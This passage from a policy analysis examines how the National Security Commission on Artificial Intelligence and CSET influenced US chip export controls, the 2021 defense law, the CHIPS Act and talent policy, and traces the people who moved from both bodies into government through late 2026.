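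The endnote doesn't list the analysis's authors or conclusions. The commission then discussed several barriers in the same chapter. European privacy law made it harder to share data. Allied forces might field AI systems that could not work together, and NATO's 29 members would adopt AI at different speeds. The commission proposed starting with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already had agreements for sharing information. CSET may have supplied some of these points, but the commission also talked to allied governments and reported that they had raised the concern about forces being unable to operate together.

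CSET's contribution on allies is easier to identify in the final report. The commission wanted the United States to coordinate the protection of research with friendly countries, and it supported this in the blueprint with findings from several 2020 CSET papers. Two-thirds of the overseas professional associations that transferred technology to China were outside the United States. A third of the scientists with awards from the Thousand Talents program, China's best-known scheme for recruiting researchers abroad, were also outside the United States, mainly in the United Kingdom, Germany and Singapore.

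These numbers support the recommendation. If much of the transfer happens in other countries, American rules alone will not cover it, and China can replace a closed American route with a British or German one. However, the figures count associations and people, so they are weak evidence of how much valuable technology moved through each.

The same endnote cites a paper from the Brookings Institution, another think tank, arguing that the United States needed allies to defend against Chinese technology transfer. Andrew Imbrie, whom the commission listed as an outside contributor, wrote it with Ryan Fedasiuk, who co-wrote two of the CSET papers cited beside it. Imbrie was therefore working with a CSET author by April 2020, which makes it more likely that he had a CSET connection himself but doesn't establish where he worked.

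The commission's plans for cooperation with allies grew over time. Its October 2020 report included a "coalition of coalitions" strategy for working through several international groups at once, and a separate blueprint for AI cooperation. In the final report, the commission made allied export controls part of the wider technology diplomacy in Chapter 15. It urged allies to pass laws letting them impose controls on their own authority. Many had been leaving such decisions to the European Union or to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls. Wassenaar works by consensus and includes Russia, so it was a poor forum for agreeing quickly on restrictions against China.

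### AI safety talks with China and Russia

In its interim report, NSCAI also said that American diplomacy should be open to working with China and Russia on AI safety and on keeping AI from making war between the major powers more likely. One possibility was an agreement not to let AI authorize the launch of nuclear weapons. The commission doubted that anyone could verify such an agreement, but thought a shared norm might still be worth pursuing.

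On AI safety, it suggested starting with American and Chinese researchers. They could meet in "track 2" talks, which involve no officials, or "track 1.5" talks, which mix officials and outsiders, and work toward a common research agenda. The first step would be to identify uses of AI that carried unacceptable risks of escalation or loss of control.

The commission cited Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* and a *Foreign Affairs* article by Paul Scharre for these ideas. It cited no CSET publication. Matheny plausibly supported the proposal, given his earlier work on existential risk and the purpose of Open Philanthropy's grant. But nothing the commission released attributes it to him, and Danzig and Scharre had already made the case in public.

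### Would chip controls help China become self-reliant?

Critics argue that chip controls defeat their own purpose. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to risk money on untested domestic machines while they can buy American ones, but a ban guarantees Chinese toolmakers a market. Reinsch (2024) argued in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that the controls were pushing China to develop its own equipment and buy more from third countries. American toolmakers would then lose revenue they could have spent on research, and as a result lose part of their technical lead.

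The commission knew of this risk from the start. In 2019 it reported warnings from American industry and universities that blocking exports could speed up China's own development and hand the Chinese market to foreign competitors. It first proposed acting with allies, which would prevent competitors from taking over the market if every important supplier joined. In the 2021 blueprint, it said that equipment purchases by new chip factories in the United States would make up for some of the sales lost in China. This would work only if Congress paid for the factories and they bought from the firms that had lost Chinese customers.

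The commission conceded part of the point about self-reliance. In a draft executive order attached to the blueprint, it wrote that controls were meant to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks". Before restricting anything, officials would have to estimate how long a rival would need to build a substitute and how much it would cost. CSET's proposal to control components also addressed self-reliance, since it would make the substitute harder to build. Khan told the website China Tech Threat, in remarks that appear on a CSET page, that policymakers needed to understand the supply chains well enough to meet their security goals with few side effects.

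Later evidence gives the commission's side some support. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that American AI chips were five times better than China's best and that the United States made far more of them. But McGuire was arguing for stricter controls, and the gap could have other causes. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reported that the allies had kept EUV machines out of China and that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, was producing only a fraction of what the American-led industry made.

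The same report found a serious gap in the 2022 US controls. SMIC and other Chinese firms were still acquiring older immersion lithography machines and adapting them to make advanced chips. These are the ArF immersion machines for which the commission had recommended presumptive denial in March 2021. This continued demand suggests that Chinese toolmakers had not yet built an adequate replacement, even after several years of the pressure that critics expected to lead to one.

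## How far did the two bodies change US policy?

Congress enacted many of the commission's proposals on how the Defense Department should organize its work on AI. It later subsidized chip factories, and the Biden administration restricted exports of chips and chip-making machines. Both steps were broadly in line with the commission's advice. The commission got much less of what it wanted on immigration, government talent and research spending. CSET's influence is easiest to see through its researchers, several of whom took White House or Commerce Department posts after the commission's final report.

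### The defense law for fiscal year 2021

The commission had its greatest success with the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which Congress passed over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. Schmidt explained its approach at an event recorded in *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. A friend who had written a doctorate on commissions told him that most of them fail because people admire the report and then do nothing, so the commission's staff drafted legislation themselves for the NDAA. By September 2020 NSCAI could tell Congress that both the House and Senate versions of the bill contained its proposals.

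Schmidt put the success rate of the commission's draft legislation at "something like two-thirds". All About Circuits, an electronics trade site, counted 17 of the commission's recommendations in the 2021 law. Both may be right, since Schmidt was estimating a share of draft texts and the site was counting recommendations. *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) more modestly commended Congress for adopting "a number of" the commission's proposals. A House member describing the bill credited a panel "led by Eric Schmidt and Bob Work" with some of its AI provisions (Congressional Record, 8 December 2020). That statement is better evidence than the commission's own count because it comes from the chamber that helped write the law.

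The exact provisions that came from the commission are harder to identify. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), from the Stanford University AI institute HAI, lists all the act's AI provisions but does not give their origins. The most likely candidates concern the Pentagon. Congress made the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and allowed the Secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology. In 2020, the commission had proposed a more senior reporting line for the center and a committee of this kind. Congress also directed the Secretary to issue new guidance on hiring AI specialists directly, which fits the commission's work on talent.

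In other cases, readers could disagree about whether a recommendation was adopted. In March 2020 the commission proposed that a body of outside experts brief the national security agencies on AI ethics. Congress created a National AI Advisory Committee with a much wider remit, covering competitiveness, the workforce and international cooperation.

The commission was one of several possible influences on the law's AI provisions. Many of the provisions built on bills that members of Congress had already introduced, as Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2021) pointed out. In *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Stanford HAI repeated its claim to a leading role in shaping the plan for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The commission wanted something similar, so both may have contributed to that provision and neither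 can take sole credit for it.

The 2021 law is good evidence of the commission's influence. It is only weak evidence that CSET influenced policy, because none of these provisions is close to the immigration proposals in CSET's early papers.

### How many recommendations did the government carry out?

The final report came two months after the law and contained far more proposals. Sheriff and Halm (2021), in *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition*, put the total at over 100, more than 50 of them within the purview of the House Armed Services Committee. In section 247 of the next NDAA, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to state whether the department would carry out each recommendation that concerned it, and to give either a plan or a reason for refusing (Stanford HAI, *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense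 Authorization Act 2022*, 2022).

Some accounts claim that the government had carried out about 20 percent of the recommendations by December 2024, usually citing two sources. The first, the same Stanford HAI summary, dates from January 2022 and doesn't contain the figure. The only remaining support is the second, a House task force report from December 2024, and the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

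If the 20 percent figure is right, the commission did somewhat worse than average. Commissions that Congress creates without a disaster to respond to have about 31 percent of their recommendations adopted in full, according to FDD (2020). The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body for cybersecurity, got 25 of its 52 legislative proposals into the 2021 law alone. Schmidt's figure of two-thirds is compatible with 20 percent, because he was talking about draft legislation and most of the final report's ideas also needed money, officials' cooperation or both.

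### Money for chips and research

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided about $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in it. The commission had asked for a tax credit and for federal money to rebuild domestic production, so it got much of what it wanted.

The timing makes it hard to give the commission much credit. Members of both parties had introduced chip subsidy bills in June 2020, and Congress put the subsidy program, still unfunded, into the 2021 NDAA before the commission's final report appeared. Chipmakers, who stood to receive the money, lobbied for it. The Wire China's *Kei Koizumi on the U.S.-China AI Competition* names Koizumi, a senior official in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as a key architect of the act. Matheny also worked on policy for that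 office and may have contributed, but his position alone doesn't show that he did. The commission probably helped to make chip subsidies a national security cause, but the measure already had powerful supporters.

The commission had less success with research spending. In their March 2021 testimony, Schmidt and colleagues asked Congress to double civilian funding for AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. That would have meant $8 billion by 2024, when civilian agencies were spending a few billion dollars a year. In May 2024 four senators from both parties, led by Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to reach $32 billion as soon as possible and named the commission as the source of the target. This is one of the best-documented cases of the commission's influence, although the senators adopted its target without securing the money.

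### The talent proposals that failed

Schmidt said in 2023 that the problems the commission had studied were "really talent problems" and that the country had done "OK, not great" on them. He named high-skilled immigration reform as unfinished work. The commission's proposal to give green cards to foreign PhD graduates came fairly close to passing. In February 2022 the House approved a bill on competition with China that would have exempted people with doctorates in science and technology from the annual limits on green cards, but negotiators left the exemption out of the CHIPS and Science Act that summer.

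Congress did not create the Digital Service Academy either. The first NDAA after the final report took smaller steps in the same direction. It formally established a naval community college that teaches subjects such as AI and software engineering, and directed the government's personnel office to create or update job categories for software and data specialists. It also required courses on emerging technology for senior military and civilian leaders, whose training had been part of the commission's workforce model.

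The different results on chips and talent probably had more to do with politics than with the quality of the advice. Companies wanted the chip subsidies, and many members of Congress could hope for a factory in their state. Export controls didn't need a vote in Congress, but changing the green card rules did, and Congress had been deadlocked on immigration for years. CSET had put much of its early effort into immigration, where a good argument was least likely to be enough to change policy.

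### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chip-making machines. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required Americans to get a license before helping China to develop or produce advanced chips. Officials would normally refuse licenses, but decide case by case for factories in China owned by American or certain allied companies.

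Under the rule, the bureau would normally refuse licenses for machines, much like the "presumptive denial" that the commission had proposed in March 2021. But the rule also controlled chips themselves, which the commission had wanted to keep on sale. The commission had also wanted allies to act together, whereas the bureau called its new chip control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if an international group of exporters adopted one. Japan and the Netherlands did not announce their own controls on machines until 2023.

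National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan previewed the administration's new approach on 16 September, three weeks before the rule, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). He was speaking at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded in October 2021 to continue the commission's work. Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director, ran the think tank, and much of the commission's staff had moved there with him.

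Sullivan's audience included many of the people who had written the commission's report, and the choice of venue shows how close its former members remained to the White House. But he also said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The administration was going further than the commission, which had asked for a lead of at least two generations.

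The rule's background section lists China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance as the official reasons. It cites a US intelligence assessment and earlier US restrictions on Chinese supercomputing organizations, including some from 2015 and 2019, but does not cite CSET or the commission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) likewise presents the controls as building on "prior policies" and actions against individual companies.

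Officials with no known tie to either body had also been working on the subject for some time. Thomas Krueger, for example, helped to formulate policy on exports of chip-making equipment at the National Security Council between 2020 and 2022, according to his biography on Just Security, a national security law website. Policy towards China was therefore hardening before the final report, and tighter controls of some kind were likely without it. CSET and the commission are more likely to have affected the design of the controls, through the people who went to work on them.

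### From CSET and the commission into government

The table lists people from the two bodies whose later government posts are on record.

| Person | Earlier role | Government post | Stated work on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET and commissioner | Led technology and national security policy at the White House until 2022 | None specified |
| Saif Khan | CSET research fellow | Director at the National Security Council, then counselor to the Commerce Secretary | Semiconductor policy |
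| Ben Buchanan | CSET senior fellow | Director at the National Security Council, then White House special advisor for AI | None specified |
| Will Hunt | CSET research analyst | Special advisor for policy at the Commerce Department, on leave from CSET | None specified |
| Christopher McGuire | Commission director for research and analysis | Deputy senior director at the National Security Council, 2022 to 2024 | Chip export controls |
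| Seth Center | Commission senior advisor | State Department | None specified |

McGuire has the clearest connection to the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire* says he crafted and implemented all of the Biden administration's semiconductor export controls while at the National Security Council. A podcast from CSIS, another Washington think tank, *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, dates his post there to 2022 but gives no month. He may have arrived too late to shape the October rule, though not the later revisions. His 2025 testimony to Congress on how far American AI chips were ahead of China's defended a policy he had helped make, so it is not an independent check on the commission's advice.

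Khan is the CSET researcher most likely to have influenced policy from inside government. *Saif Khan*, a biography published by IFP, a think tank where he later worked, lists semiconductors among his subjects at the National Security Council, and ARLIS's biography confirms the post. Neither biography gives dates. ARLIS lists export controls among his areas of experience, but neither page ties them to his White House job. Khan had written CSET's main proposals on export controls, so his colleagues very likely consulted him about them, but this is an inference from his expertise and his job.

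The evidence on the others is thinner. RAND's *Jason Matheny* shows that Matheny left for RAND, a large research organization, by July 2022, three months before the rule came out. Officials must have begun preparing such a complicated rule earlier, and the post he left covered technology and national security, but the biography doesn't mention chips. CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) lists Buchanan's two White House posts. CSET reported that Hunt was seconded to the Commerce Department, which runs both the export controls and the chip subsidies, but didn't say what he worked on there. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Staff List* includes Center, whom Schmidt met again in 2023 at a meeting of senior State Department officials.

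Schmidt considered it part of the plan for former staff to join the government, where they could extend the commission's influence beyond its final report. He called them "your emissaries" and compared them to a supplier's own person inside a company, who makes the company more likely to buy.

The policy may also explain the appointments, however. An administration that has decided to be tough on Chinese chipmaking will look for people who understand chips, and in 2021 few people outside industry had studied export controls on chip-making machines as closely as Khan. Both explanations can be true, since officials chosen for their views still decide many details.

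### Did the funder's priorities become policy?

In October 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew lawmakers' attention from present harms such as bias to speculative catastrophes. They also feared that licensing rules for advanced AI would protect the leading companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organization, and Horizon denied promoting any particular policy through its fellows.

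Horizon's director was Remco Zwetsloot, who had co-written CSET's two papers on AI talent, so the article concerns some of the same people. But it describes a program that began after the commission had closed, so it doesn't show that the foundation's money changed what the commission recommended. The article is evidence that the foundation paid for access to policymakers, and fellows can affect what an office works on even without instructions.

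Comments from three groups that shared the foundation's worries about AI suggest that the commission had other priorities. In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which all worked on the risks of advanced AI, sent the commission *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. They argued that competition between great powers "cannot be the sole focus" of American thinking about AI and security. They wanted more attention to arms races, accidents, pandemics and climate change, and singled out the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, for its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

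Their recommendations included rewarding safety above speed in the Defense Department, improving emergency communication with rival governments, and holding regular talks on AI safety with competitors as well as allies. They also warned that excessive barriers to foreign students and investment could make the US less competitive. They praised the commission's work on allies and the pandemic.

The final report addressed some of these concerns. In their testimony on it, Schmidt and colleagues called for making biosecurity a top priority, for talks with competitors about AI and crises, and for Russia and China to join the United States in keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commission had raised the nuclear idea in 2019, before the comment. But half of the report was about "winning the technology competition", and the commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous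 weapons. If Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would get the commission to put the risks of advanced AI first, it would have been disappointed.

### Chip and talent policy in late 2026

The second Trump administration loosened export controls on chips and tightened those on chipmaking equipment. In August 2025 it allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell some AI chips to China in return for a 15 percent payment to the government. CNAS's *Export Controls* (2025) includes an interview about this arrangement. The same month, the administration announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licenses to send equipment to their factories in China. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) quoted Liza Tobin, a former National Security Council official, who thought the chip sales gave China a bridge to self-reliance.

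In 2021 the commission had recommended roughly this policy of selling chips while withholding the machines that make them. But it had not proposed charging for access, and the resemblance is not evidence that anyone in the administration was following its report.

Several people from the earlier debate opposed the looser policy. CSET researcher Sam Bresnick argued that relaxing the limits on AI chips would undermine the long-term American advantage. In June, Schneider discussed the administration's AI policy with McGuire in *Emergency Pod* (2026), and its publicity highlighted a complaint that loopholes still let chips go to China. The same month Feith, a former National Security Council official from outside both bodies, defended export controls before the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026). Members of both parties in the House had also proposed extending the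 controls. According to CSET's *Export Controls* page, Bloomberg used a CSET explainer in its coverage of new legislation on AI chips.

On 19 November 2026 the government closed one large gap in its controls, which had let Chinese companies use advanced American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centers abroad. Sellers now need a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The commission's main proposals had dealt with the sale of chips and machines, and remote access became a much more important problem after 2021. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill, The Washington Sun (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval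 to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

The government has moved away from the commission's advice on talent. The commission wanted to attract skilled foreigners, but in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, their main work permit. The green card exemption for PhD graduates and the Digital Service Academy both need an act of Congress and remain proposals.
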